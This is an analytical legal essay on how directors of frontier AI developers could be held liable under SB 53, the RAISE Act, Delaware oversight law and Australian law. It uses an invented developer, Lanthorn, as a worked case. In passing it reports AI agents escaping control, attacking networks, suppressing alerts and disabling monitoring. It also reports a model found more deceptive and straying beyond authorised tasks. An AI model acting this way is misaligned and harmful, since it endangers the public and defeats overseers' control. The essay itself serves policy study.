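Lanthorn is a Delaware public benefit corporation listed on Nasdaq, with headquarters in San Francisco and a Sydney office that sells to Australian businesses. Its annual revenue is $5 billion, and its charter has an exculpation clause. Six of its seven directors are non-executives, and the seventh is the chief executive.

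In February 2027 Lanthorn is about to release a model that can work unsupervised for days. In its published safety framework, Lanthorn promises not to release a model until tests have ruled out the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human direction. The head of safety tells the board in a two-page memo that the tests cannot rule this out, and asks for three more months. The memo is near the front of the board papers. The directors spend the meeting on pricing and the launch date, then approve release in the United States and Australia. The minutes do not mention the memo.

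### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 places its heaviest obligations on developers of frontier models whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company like Lanthorn must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a model;
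- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally;
- report critical safety incidents;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own danger thresholds, and the state can penalise it for not keeping to them. The law itself does not set a level of danger above which a company may not release a model. Lanthorn's release is unlawful because Lanthorn promised not to make it. A competitor with a vaguer framework could lawfully release an identical model.

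New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 align the act with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the detailed rules, which still differ from California's in some respects.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
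|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened |
| Who can sue for a penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
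| Other costs | None payable to the state | A share of the new office's running costs |

Both states reduced their penalties before settling on these figures. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 shows that the maximum was cut from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If the new model earns Lanthorn $600 million a year, it earns $1 million about every 15 hours. The company pays these penalties, and neither law penalizes a director who approved the release.

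### How breaking a safety law helps a shareholder

SB 53 may matter more to Lanthorn's directors as evidence in a Caremark claim than as a source of fines. The court that ruled on Boeing's door plug contrasted business risks with "black-and-white legal obligations", which directors have no discretion to disobey, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*.

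Before SB 53, a board that released a dangerous model would often have taken only a business risk. A shareholder of Lanthorn can now allege that state law bound the company to its framework, and that the directors approved the release after being told in the memo that Lanthorn had not met its own condition for it. That conduct comes close to knowingly causing the company to break the law.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under either statute, and the RAISE Act expressly gives private plaintiffs no right to sue over violations. But a shareholder would sue to enforce the directors' duty to Lanthorn, using the violation as evidence, and both statutes leave rights under other laws intact. Directors could object that such a suit bypasses the legislatures' choice of enforcer, though Delaware's courts have long heard oversight claims based on laws enforced mainly by governments,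 such as those against money laundering.

The shareholder would have more trouble if the framework were unclear. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. A shareholder who argues that a company violated its framework should expect a similar denial, and a judge is less likely to infer bad faith if the directors could reasonably have thought the release was allowed.

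A company can also change its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so Lanthorn could perhaps have dropped its promise on the morning of the release. That might have avoided the violation, but it would have left good evidence that the people who made the change knew what the tests had shown.

### Before any harm

Suppose the model is on sale and nothing has gone wrong. A shareholder would have an arguable case of bad faith, because a short, clear warning reached every director and concerned both the company's main product and a legal obligation. It is unclear whether the directors understood the warning and chose to ignore it. A judge could infer from the minutes that they did not discuss it, but the directors might say they never read it, which sounds more like carelessness than bad faith.

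The shareholder's claim for damages would fail anyway because Lanthorn has lost nothing. Investors with at least $2 million of stock could instead bring a balancing suit and ask the court to halt sales. The law protects only informed balancing decisions, and directors who overlooked the memo were arguably uninformed. But the investors would first have to learn about the memo, and their lawyers could not expect a share of any damages.

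ASIC does not need to prove a loss, and it would have a strong case that Lanthorn's directors were careless because, unlike Star's non-executives, they had the central fact in front of them. The approval covered release in Australia, so ASIC could also make a good argument that section 180 applied.

The directors could argue that approving the release was a business judgment. They would then have to prove that they had informed themselves to the extent they reasonably believed appropriate, which would be difficult if they had not read the two-page memo. ASIC would still have to show what a reasonable director would have done next. It seems that a reasonable director would at least have asked the head of safety to explain the memo, but the court might not accept that every reasonable director would have delayed the release.

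ASIC is unlikely to sue at this stage because it probably would not know about the memo. California's attorney general is more likely to hear about it, because SB 53 bars Lanthorn from retaliating against safety staff who manage the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. The state could then seek up to $1 million from Lanthorn for failing to follow its framework, and perhaps another $1 million if the company had misled the public about its compliance.

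### After a near miss

Three months later, copies of the model break into the network of a Sydney hospital. Staff disconnect the copies before any patient is harmed, and Lanthorn spends $30 million on an investigation, repairs and compensation.

A shareholder now has a modest loss to recover. If the lawyers received a sixth of the money, as in the first Boeing case, they could earn at most $5 million. The evidence about the directors' original decision has not changed, but the near miss is itself a warning. If the board kept the model on sale without asking what had happened, a shareholder could challenge that decision more easily than the first, much as Boeing's shareholders relied on the board's conduct between the two crashes.

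ASIC would have a victim in Sydney and a reason to investigate. It could demand documents from Lanthorn's local office, but the board papers and most of the witnesses would be in California. Harm to the company would be much easier to foresee after the near miss, which would help ASIC most if the directors again did nothing.

Lanthorn might not have to report the near miss under either state's AI law. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Even without such harm, an incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly analysis explains that lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

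Even if Lanthorn filed a report, the report would be exempt from California's public records law. California may pass such reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but foreign regulators are not on the list. New York may send them to "other governmental entities", which might include ASIC.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an example of how a state can respond to a near miss. The suit concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which KQED reports involved more than 17,000 automated actions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

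California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

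Bonta wants the court to change how OpenAI operates and to take any profits it made from unlawful practices. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, a defendant would owe $1 million for 400 violations, which is SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The complaint includes placeholders for 100 others but does not name any director.

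Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* quotes Bonta's accusation that OpenAI "disregarded red flags". Delaware judges also use the term "red flags" in oversight cases. If Bonta's evidence becomes public, shareholders could use it, but they would still have to show that the warnings had reached the board.

### After 60 deaths and $2 billion in damage

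Now suppose nobody stops the attack in time. It spreads through hospitals in Australia and the United States, kills 60 people and does $2 billion in property damage. Either figure would meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

Shareholders' lawyers would probably compete to bring the case, because the loss would be large and there would be an insurance policy to pay towards it. Lanthorn would face claims from bereaved families, lose customers and perhaps see its business collapse. News reports and official investigations would provide the credible basis for a books-and-records demand, and the memo should be among the formal board papers. The directors might claim that the 2025 list does not cover the memo, but they received it for a meeting at which they acted by approving the release.

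The deaths would not, however, prove bad faith, which depends on what the directors knew and intended when they approved the release in February. Their lawyers could argue that the head of safety had reported uncertainty, not a finding that the model was dangerous, and that the shareholders were reading the memo with hindsight. Without the framework, the question would be close. But because the framework promised to rule out the danger, uncertainty was a reason not to release, so the suit should survive a motion to dismiss.

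ASIC would be under heavy public pressure to act and could seek penalties and bans. It would have the same evidence of carelessness as before the attack and would still have to persuade American witnesses to cooperate. If it also wanted compensation for Lanthorn, it would have to prove that a careful board would have prevented the loss.

SB 53's maximum penalty would still be $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the property damage. State officials would therefore probably rely on other laws and might sue individuals. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, along with five OpenAI companies, under consumer-protection and other laws, according to PPC Land (2026). That case is about ChatGPT's alleged danger to the public and does not depend on the duties that directors owe their company.

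| | Shareholder's case | ASIC's case | Most likely plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any harm | Bad faith arguable; no loss | Carelessness strong; ASIC unlikely to know | California's attorney general, if an employee reports the violation |
| After the near miss | Bad faith stronger if the board ignores it; $30 million loss | Carelessness strong; clear Australian connection | A state attorney general, against the company |
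| After the deaths | Bad faith still disputed; very large loss | Carelessness strong; evidence mostly overseas | Shareholders and state attorneys general, then perhaps ASIC |

### If the release was lawful

If Lanthorn's framework had promised only that the company would "take test results into account", the release might not break any statute, and the shareholder's case would be much weaker. The directors would rely on the Citigroup and SolarWinds rulings and describe the release as a business risk. The shareholder could reply that a warning about mass harm is different from a warning about mortgage losses, but no Delaware court has yet accepted an oversight claim on that basis alone.

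Lanthorn's status as a public benefit corporation would not solve this problem, because failing to balance profit against the public's interests is not ordinarily bad faith.

ASIC's case would change little, because ASIC does not have to show that Lanthorn broke any law. An unlawful release would add fines to the harm a reasonable director would foresee, but the lawsuits and lost customers would be foreseeable anyway. The choice between the two routes matters most in this variation.

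The two state laws therefore give developers an incentive to keep their safety promises vague, because specific promises give the attorney general and the developer's own shareholders much more to enforce. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover certain subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but leaves the developer largely free to decide how strict to be.

### If the release was profitable

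Profit is no defence in Delaware if the directors knew that the release was unlawful. But if nothing had gone wrong, shareholders would have had little reason to complain, because the company would have gained an extra $600 million. After the near miss, the directors could argue that the company was still $570 million better off. A shareholder would answer that unlawful profits should not cancel out the losses, but few investors would pay to litigate the point.

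Under section 180, a reasonable director weighs the expected profit among other factors. Suppose a disaster would cost Lanthorn $20 billion, mostly in lost business, and that the three-month delay would remove 90% of the risk. If the chance of disaster without a delay is 1%, the first-year figures are as follows.

| | Release now | Wait three months |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if nothing goes wrong | $600 million | $450 million |
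| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss from disaster | $200 million | $20 million |
| Expected result | $400 million | $430 million |

Waiting is better by $30 million, even for shareholders who care only about money. But if the chance of disaster is below about 0.8%, releasing immediately is better for them. The head of safety could not say whether the model's risk was above or below that threshold. A director who asked about the risk, took advice and decided that it was small enough might well be protected. Lanthorn's directors did not ask, so ASIC could argue that they had never weighed the profit against the risk.

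Harm to other people that Lanthorn would not have to pay for would favour waiting if it counted, but section 180 protects only the company's own interests.

### If management withheld the warning

Suppose instead that the chief executive removed the memo before the papers went out. The six non-executives would have a good defence against both the regulator and shareholders. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI does not alter Delaware's standard and that directors cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appeared. A shareholder would have to show that the board had no system at all for hearing about safety, as at Blue Bell.

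Matera more usefully suggests that directors watch for signs that their monitoring has stopped working. For example, a fall in safety alerts could mean that the company is safer or that the alerts have failed. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint refers to OpenAI's own disclosure that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A board that learned of something like this and still accepted reassuring reports would be in a worse position than one that had never been told.

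SB 53 also makes warnings harder to hide by requiring quarterly reports to the board of employees' safety concerns, although the company need not share a concern with a director whom the employee accuses. A chief executive who kept these reports from the rest of the board would cause Lanthorn to break the law. If the directors saw no report for a year, they should at least ask whether the reporting channel was working.

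The chief executive would be the main target. In January 2026 Delaware's Chancellor McCormick allowed claims to proceed against the chief executive of eXp World Holdings, whom shareholders accused of concealing reports of sexual assault (Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures*). Claims against some other directors and officers also survived. At Lanthorn, the six blameless directors would control the company's claim against the chief executive and could decide not to sue. ASIC could sue without their consent, and its wins against Star's chief executive and general counsel would be close precedents.

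### Whether boards are already exposed

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that some boards of companies that use recursive self-improvement already risk liability under Delaware's oversight law. In recursive self-improvement, an AI makes lasting changes to how it improves itself, with little human review, and each change helps it make the next. Such a system can overwrite the records that explain its behaviour, which leaves managers with nothing to audit or report to the board.

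The argument for bad faith is that companies choose to work this way when they could keep logs that nobody can alter and require a person to approve each important change. If they decline because monitoring is expensive, their failure is deliberate. But a deliberate choice by engineers or managers does not show that the directors knew about it. The Stanford article largely concedes this, accepting that the case changes when directors were "specifically advised of the risk and chose to proceed". Lanthorn's memo is that kind of evidence.

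The article also acknowledges that no court has treated the controllability of such systems as a central risk of the kind in *Marchand*. It suggests that a logistics company whose software rewrites itself overnight might make a cleaner test case than an AI laboratory. This seems doubtful, because SB 53 would not apply to a company that had not trained a frontier model, and its shareholders would have to find another law that the company had broken.

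The article ends by admitting that "No case has yet been brought". In May 2026 Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, confirmed that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Shareholders have since sued several boards over AI, but apparently none over a catastrophic risk:

- In August, an Apple shareholder accused directors and executives of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI (Konnath (2026), in *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*).
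- In November, a suit accused Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about unlawful use of creative works, images and voiceprints in training (Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*).
- In December, an Oracle investor accused its board of concealing the risks of its spending on data centres (Corso (2026), in *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks*).

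The Apple and Alphabet cases allege lawbreaking, and the Oracle case is about money. That is roughly what one would expect from lawyers who need an illegal act or a large loss.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with warnings

OpenAI's handling of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra contrasts with the conduct of Lanthorn's board. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes this explanation to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

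In a case against Lanthorn's directors, ASIC could use OpenAI's decision as evidence that a competitive AI developer can delay a release when test results are bad. ASIC lacked such evidence in its failed case over Freedom Insurance. But the decision does not show what OpenAI's directors did, since managers may have stopped the release before the board had to consider it.

Anthropic received a warning more like the one in Lanthorn's memo, though from outside the company. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report claiming that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developer's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and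 was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This review alone would probably not be a red flag in Delaware, because METR agreed that the risk was low. There is also no public sign that Anthropic's directors ignored it. A careful director would still want to know what evidence would settle the question and how the answer might change as the models become more capable. If the directors never asked and a later model caused the kind of harm METR had discussed, ASIC could use the review much more effectively than a shareholder who had to prove bad faith.

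### ASIC's cybersecurity case against FIIG

The nearest Australian precedent on technical risk concerns FIIG Securities, an investment firm that held about A$3 billion or more of its clients' assets. In May 2023 hackers downloaded about 385 gigabytes of its data, including clients' personal information. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited*, Justice Derrington (2026) ordered the firm to pay a A$2.5 million penalty that it had agreed with ASIC, plus A$500,000 towards ASIC's costs.

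FIIG knew that it could be hacked and what might follow. For more than four years, it did not scan its network for weaknesses or check its security alerts daily, and it left a well-known flaw unrepaired for most of that time. It also failed to follow some of its own security policies. Justice Derrington stressed that a successful attack does not alone prove that a firm's defences were inadequate, since nobody can prevent every attack. A court could similarly ask whether Lanthorn had adequate safeguards and used them, without expecting its models to be perfectly safe.

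The penalty was about twice the A$1.2 million that proper security would have cost, and about 8% of the firm's annual turnover. The judge wanted to make sure that breaking the law was not cheaper than complying. At the same percentage of turnover, Lanthorn would pay $400 million, whereas SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. FIIG must also pay an ASIC-approved independent expert to identify any further improvements it needs, and its chief executive must then attest to ASIC that they are in place.

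The FIIG case would give ASIC limited help against Lanthorn's directors. ASIC sued only the firm, not any individuals, and relied on duties that apply only to holders of a financial services licence, which an AI developer would not ordinarily need. FIIG also admitted its breaches, so the judge did not have to choose between rival experts. Security specialists broadly agree that companies should repair known flaws and protect their passwords. There is much less agreement about how to prove that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability, so Lanthorn's directors would have good reason to contest whatever standard ASIC proposed.

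## Choices in designing a public enforcer for AI boards

No American agency is specifically charged with enforcing directors' oversight duties, at AI developers or anywhere else. A legislator who wanted to create such an enforcer would have to decide who brings the cases, how much fault to require, whom the duty protects, whether harm must occur first, and what to do about shareholder suits. These choices affect one another. For example, a low standard of fault is easier to defend if the sanctions are modest, and a regulator that can act before any harm occurs needs much better information than one that waits for a disaster.

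### Who brings the cases

Jones and Welsh describe three ways to bring public enforcement into American law: through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), state attorneys general, or judges hearing shareholder suits.

The SEC already has some of the necessary powers. Since 1990 it has been able to ask courts to bar people who commit securities fraud from serving as directors or officers of public companies. In 2002 Congress lowered the test from "substantial unfitness" to "unfitness" and let the SEC impose bars in its own proceedings. Congress also gave directors new oversight tasks in 2002 and 2010, but created no way to hold them accountable for neglecting those tasks. Jones and Welsh would give the SEC that power. Its staff could use it in existing investigations, so the extra cost should be small.

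This would not be enough for AI safety. The tasks Congress had in mind were mainly financial, and a barred director could stay on the board of OpenAI because it is not a public company. Congress would have to write a safety duty and extend the bars to private companies. The SEC might still be reluctant to act. Jones and Welsh quote a former head of enforcement who said that the agency had brought more than 1,800 cases in three years but sued fewer than a dozen outside directors. The SEC would probably treat AI safety as a question of what companies tell investors, so it would bring many cases about misleading statements and none about how a board responded to a bad test result.

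State attorneys general can already sue the directors of charities, and Jones and Welsh would extend that power to the directors of businesses. They acknowledge that few attorneys general have had the money or inclination to pursue charity directors vigorously. Critics also distrust attorneys general's motives, since the office is a common route to becoming governor. Jones and Welsh reply that voters would probably support cases against business directors, and that it is odd to criticise officials for enforcement that voters like. This reply is less convincing for catastrophic risk, because suing over a near miss that the public never noticed would win few votes. If politics drove enforcement, attorneys general would tend to sue over events already in the news, and to name the company but no directors.

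States also have a financial reason not to adopt such a law, because companies choose where to incorporate and a state that makes directors uncomfortable may lose their business. Jones and Welsh therefore think the best way to get states to act is to campaign for a federal law. Bubb and Cohen cite the recent example of eXp World Holdings, which told its shareholders in 2026 that pending derivative suits were a factor in its decision to consider moving to Texas. Legislators should watch for AI developers doing the same soon after a new duty takes effect. A federal duty would apply wherever a company incorporated. A state could instead impose the duty on anyone who develops or sells models there, though directors would probably argue that only the state of incorporation may regulate them.

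Letting judges impose bans would require no new agency. A judge hearing a shareholder suit could ban a careless director from future board service without evidence of bad faith, because exculpation clauses block only damages. The shareholders' lawyers would earn a fee, giving them a reason to bring cases they now avoid. But Bubb and Cohen point out that asking for an order instead of damages does not by itself excuse a shareholder from first asking the directors to sue. Unless the legislature provided that a director facing a ban could not control the company's claim, there might be nobody who could ask a judge for a ban.

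Hill and Shapira find the Australian model more promising than the British one. They consider a dedicated regulator the only viable alternative for people who want individual accountability but doubt that private suits serve wider social goals. Prosecuting companies has not worked well. In the mid-1990s, for example, Australia changed its criminal law so that a company could be found guilty because of a bad corporate culture, but prosecutors have rarely relied on this provision.

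Hill and Shapira also warn about regulatory capture. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to it because it would deal with perhaps five large companies and would have to recruit many of its experts from them. One protection would be to assign supervision and litigation to separate agencies, as New York's AI law does. An agency with no continuing relationship with the developers might be more willing to sue them, although each agency could leave a difficult case to the other.

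Regulatory capture would be hard to detect from the number of cases. With so few developers, a year without a case might mean that their boards had behaved well. The legislature could require the regulator to publish how many serious incidents it had examined and why it had not sued. Repeatedly settling with companies without pursuing their directors would suggest capture, as would suing only small start-ups.

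### How much fault to require

Jones and Welsh argue that American courts require proof of bad faith, not just carelessness, partly because of the size of the sanction. Damages depend on the company's loss, so one mistake at a huge company could ruin a director, and judges are reluctant to do that for inattention alone. A ban or capped penalty can be set according to how much the director was to blame. A former senior enforcement officer at ASIC told one of the two authors that the agency regarded disqualification as its most important sanction.

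Australia has raised its maximum penalty since Jones and Welsh wrote, which weakens their argument that the sanctions are mild. A legislator who wanted courts to punish carelessness might do better to rely on bans and moderate penalties, and reserve very large penalties for bad faith.

Bubb and Cohen propose an intermediate standard, gross negligence, as part of a plan to replace the Caremark duty with two separate duties.

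| | Duty to monitor the business | Duty to oversee compliance with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Business performance and serious operational risks, including lawful ones | Breaches of laws that forbid conduct, even if they are not central to the business |
| Fault required | Gross negligence | Gross negligence for inattention; bad faith for choosing to break the law |
| Can a charter excuse directors from damages? | Yes, unless they acted in bad faith | No |
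| Damages | The company's loss after subtracting any gains | The company's loss, ignoring profits from breaking the law |

A court deciding whether a board was grossly negligent would ask whether any reasonable board could have thought the oversight system, and the board's use of it, adequate. The court would also consider the company's incentives. Bubb and Cohen give the example of a trucking company that monitors its drivers' hours but rewards deliveries that drivers can make only by working illegally long shifts. An AI developer that tied managers' bonuses to release dates could face similar criticism.

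Under this plan, a reckless but lawful release would fall under the duty to monitor the business, so an exculpation clause could still protect the directors from damages. A public enforcer could fill that gap, because exculpation clauses limit what directors owe the company and its shareholders. They should not prevent a regulator from obtaining a penalty or ban, though a careful legislature would say so expressly.

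If the standard is too strict, board seats may stay empty, as is often feared, or companies may spend defensively on longer safety papers without doing more testing. Jones and Welsh report that capable directors continued to serve in Australia despite ASIC's cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but they did not count the people who declined to serve, and ASIC sued very few directors. If the standard is too lenient, investigators will keep closing cases because they cannot prove what directors knew.

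### Whether the duty protects the company or the public

A duty owed to the company fits existing law, but it would require directors to consider deaths only to the extent that they cause the company losses. Jones and Welsh note that by 2012, thirty states had laws recognising that directors could consider employees, communities and other groups. These laws let directors consider the public but do not require them to protect it.

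Bubb and Cohen would protect the public through directors' duty to oversee compliance with the law. They argue that a board told to serve everyone can justify almost any decision as good for someone. A duty to obey particular laws gives directors much less room to do this.

They base the duty on the legal scholar Robert Cooter's distinction between prices and sanctions. A tax on each tonne of pollution is a price, because the company may pollute if it pays. A fine for driving through a red light is a sanction, because the driver is supposed to stop even if the journey is worth more than the fine. Legislatures tend to use sanctions when they know what people should do but cannot quantify the harm from doing otherwise. Officials usually set the fine to deter the conduct, not to match the harm. A company that breaks the law whenever the profit exceeds the expected fine may therefore do far more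 harm than it pays for.

This reasoning applies well to California's SB 53, whose maximum penalty was far smaller than what Lanthorn, the invented developer in the worked case, expected to earn from its release. On Bubb and Cohen's account, prohibited conduct stays prohibited even when the fine is low, so directors who knowingly approved an unlawful release because they could easily afford the penalty would be acting in bad faith. They could lobby to change an outdated safety rule or challenge it in court, but they could not ignore it.

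This approach is weak for AI because the law forbids developers little beyond breaking their own voluntary promises. To protect the public from lawful but dangerous decisions, a legislature would have to add a direct duty, such as requiring directors to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm to anyone. It could let only the regulator enforce this duty, so that directors would not face claims from millions of people.

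Directors would probably defend a risky release by pointing to other public benefits, such as faster medical research or staying ahead of a less careful competitor. If courts always accepted this defense, a duty to the public would be too vague to be useful. A duty owed only to the company would have a different flaw, because courts ruling on a fatal disaster would mainly discuss fines and lost customers and say little about the people who died.

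### Whether a case needs harm or a broken law

A regulator that must wait for harm will act too late to prevent the first catastrophe. If it must prove that a law was broken, companies have a reason to keep their safety promises vague. Section 180 requires neither harm nor a broken law, and Ireland has moved partway towards this approach for financial firms. According to legalblog.ie's *Individual Accountability*, a 2023 Irish law lets the regulator act against managers who took part in a firm's wrongdoing without first proving the case against the firm. Senior executives' new duty is still to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking financial services law, so it depends on there being rules to break.

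If the regulator can bring a case without showing harm or a broken law, the judge has to decide what a careful board would have done, often with little established practice to go by. ASIC's defeat against Star's non-executives shows how hard it can be to prove that directors fell short of that standard. The legislature could help by specifying some of the steps a board must take. For example, it could require directors to read the risk assessment before approving a new model, record their questions and get written answers. It could also require managers to report every loss of control over a model to the board within a fixed number of days. The regulator could then sue over a missed step without showing that the model was dangerous.

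Companies can easily follow such rules without becoming any safer. Hill and Shapira observe that regulators find it hard to judge a company's culture, and that their demands often produce compliance programmes that are mostly for show. The warning sign would be board minutes that repeat the same questions and answers before every release, at companies whose boards never delay one. If the law did allow penalties only where a rule had been broken, the regulator should compare successive versions of each developer's framework to see whether firm promises are disappearing.

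### Whether private suits should remain

None of these proposals requires abolishing shareholder suits, and Hill and Shapira think the strengths of one method can make up for the weaknesses of another. They want Delaware's judges to interpret shareholders' inspection rights broadly, because directors are more likely to pay attention if lawyers might read internal messages. A legislature could go further and restore access to informal messages when the suspected failure involves a catastrophic risk.

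Bubb and Cohen would rely on shareholders even to enforce the duty that protects the public. American law already uses private plaintiffs in this way, since a person who sues over fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money recovered. Bubb and Cohen's rule on damages is meant to make a suit worth bringing for shareholders even when breaking the law was profitable. Lanthorn's shareholders, for instance, could seek the full $30 million that the near miss cost, whatever the release had earned, if they proved that the directors' breach had caused the loss.

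The regulator would still have to handle near misses that cost the company nothing. Private suits would be most useful when the regulator had been captured or had run out of money.

Creating a regulator could accidentally weaken shareholder suits. Just as Vice Chancellor Will left a director's harassment of employees to employment law, a judge might leave AI safety to the new agency. The new statute should therefore expressly preserve shareholders' existing claims. Otherwise, the problem might go unnoticed until judges had dismissed a series of suits by citing the regulator's existence.

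Strong private suits also give companies a reason to leave Delaware. Bubb and Cohen reply that Delaware risks losing authority to Congress as well as companies to Texas, since Congress may take over parts of company law after a scandal, as it did after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. But this pressure is strongest after a disaster, so it may do little to stop states from weakening their laws beforehand.

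### Naming a manager for each risk

Oversight law focuses on the board, but managers below it make many of the important decisions. After a disaster, directors and managers may each be able to say that someone else was responsible. Australia and the United Kingdom have tried to solve this by making financial companies name the person responsible for each part of the business.

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. It followed a recommendation of the Hayne royal commission. ASIC runs it with the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees the financial soundness of these companies. All directors and senior executives are "accountable persons", according to AICD's *Financial accountability regime roadmap for future governance reforms*. Under the *Financial Accountability Regime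 Act 2023* (2023), each of them must:

- act with honesty, integrity, skill, care and diligence;
- deal openly and cooperatively with the regulators;
- take reasonable steps to prevent anything likely to damage the company's financial standing or reputation for soundness;
- take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of specified financial laws.

Reasonable steps include having proper risk controls, guarding against bad delegation, finding and fixing problems, and responding to suspected breaches. The named people's responsibilities must together cover the whole business. If two people share a responsibility, each is fully accountable for it.

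Large companies (for banks, those with more than A$20 billion in assets) must also give the regulators a statement of each person's responsibilities and a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. ASIC and APRA's *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), a draft guide for companies, warns against naming so many junior people that nobody is really accountable, or so few that they do not control what they answer for.

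A company must hold back at least 40% of each accountable person's variable pay, such as bonuses, generally for four years. If the person breaches a duty, the company must reduce that pay in proportion and tell the regulators. The regulators can also disqualify the person. Parliament debated fining individuals directly for breaches, according to Clayton Utz's *The Financial Accountability Regime is finally here*, but did not add this to the law. The company can face a civil penalty, and Bright Law notes that individuals can too if they were knowingly involved in its breach.

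The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016, in response to the financial crisis. A regulator must approve senior managers before they start, whereas in Australia the company declares the person suitable and registration follows automatically. According to ASFA's *Financial Accountability Regime* (2025), a comparison by an Australian pension industry body, British senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the rules, and they must delegate only to suitable people. Firms must certify each year that certain staff below this level are fit for their jobs.

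### What these regimes have achieved

The evidence on the British regime comes mostly from the companies it regulates. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to a consultation, many of them from financial firms and their trade associations. Large firms complained that they had to make thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificates had become a formality. A minority thought certification encouraged a sense of personal responsibility below the top level.

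The government and regulators, including the PRA, aim to halve the regime's administrative burden. The government plans to remove certification from the statute so that regulators can replace it with lighter rules, and it will let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval. But it is keeping individual accountability for senior managers, and the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) found that firms widely wanted a simpler regime that kept its benefits. This suggests that naming senior people is worth more than certifying large numbers of staff, though it does not show that either reduced misconduct.

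Hill and Shapira cite criticism that some British reforms led financial firms to treat culture as box-ticking, using measurements of doubtful value. The Australian regime is too new to judge fairly. In *How Australia’s Financial Accountability Regime Aims to Strengthen Corporate Accountability* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Tim Bowley and Steve Kourabas consider it a useful model for other industries, but they base this view on its design.

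The evidence that public enforcement in general changes behaviour is slightly better. Welsh counted Australian companies' announcements of price-sensitive information between 1993 and 2007, and found a marked increase immediately after ASIC stepped up enforcement. Most of the company officials she interviewed said enforcement made them review their procedures. But announcing more information is much easier than running a dangerous business safely, and Jones and Welsh accept that nobody can reliably measure compliance with the duty of care.

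### Copying them for AI

An AI version would need its own list of responsibilities. The most important would probably be testing for dangerous abilities, protecting models from theft, controlling models used inside the company, reporting incidents and approving releases. The Australian regime covers subsidiaries that substantially affect the main company. An AI version would need a similar rule to cover Alphabet, whose AI laboratory is a subsidiary.

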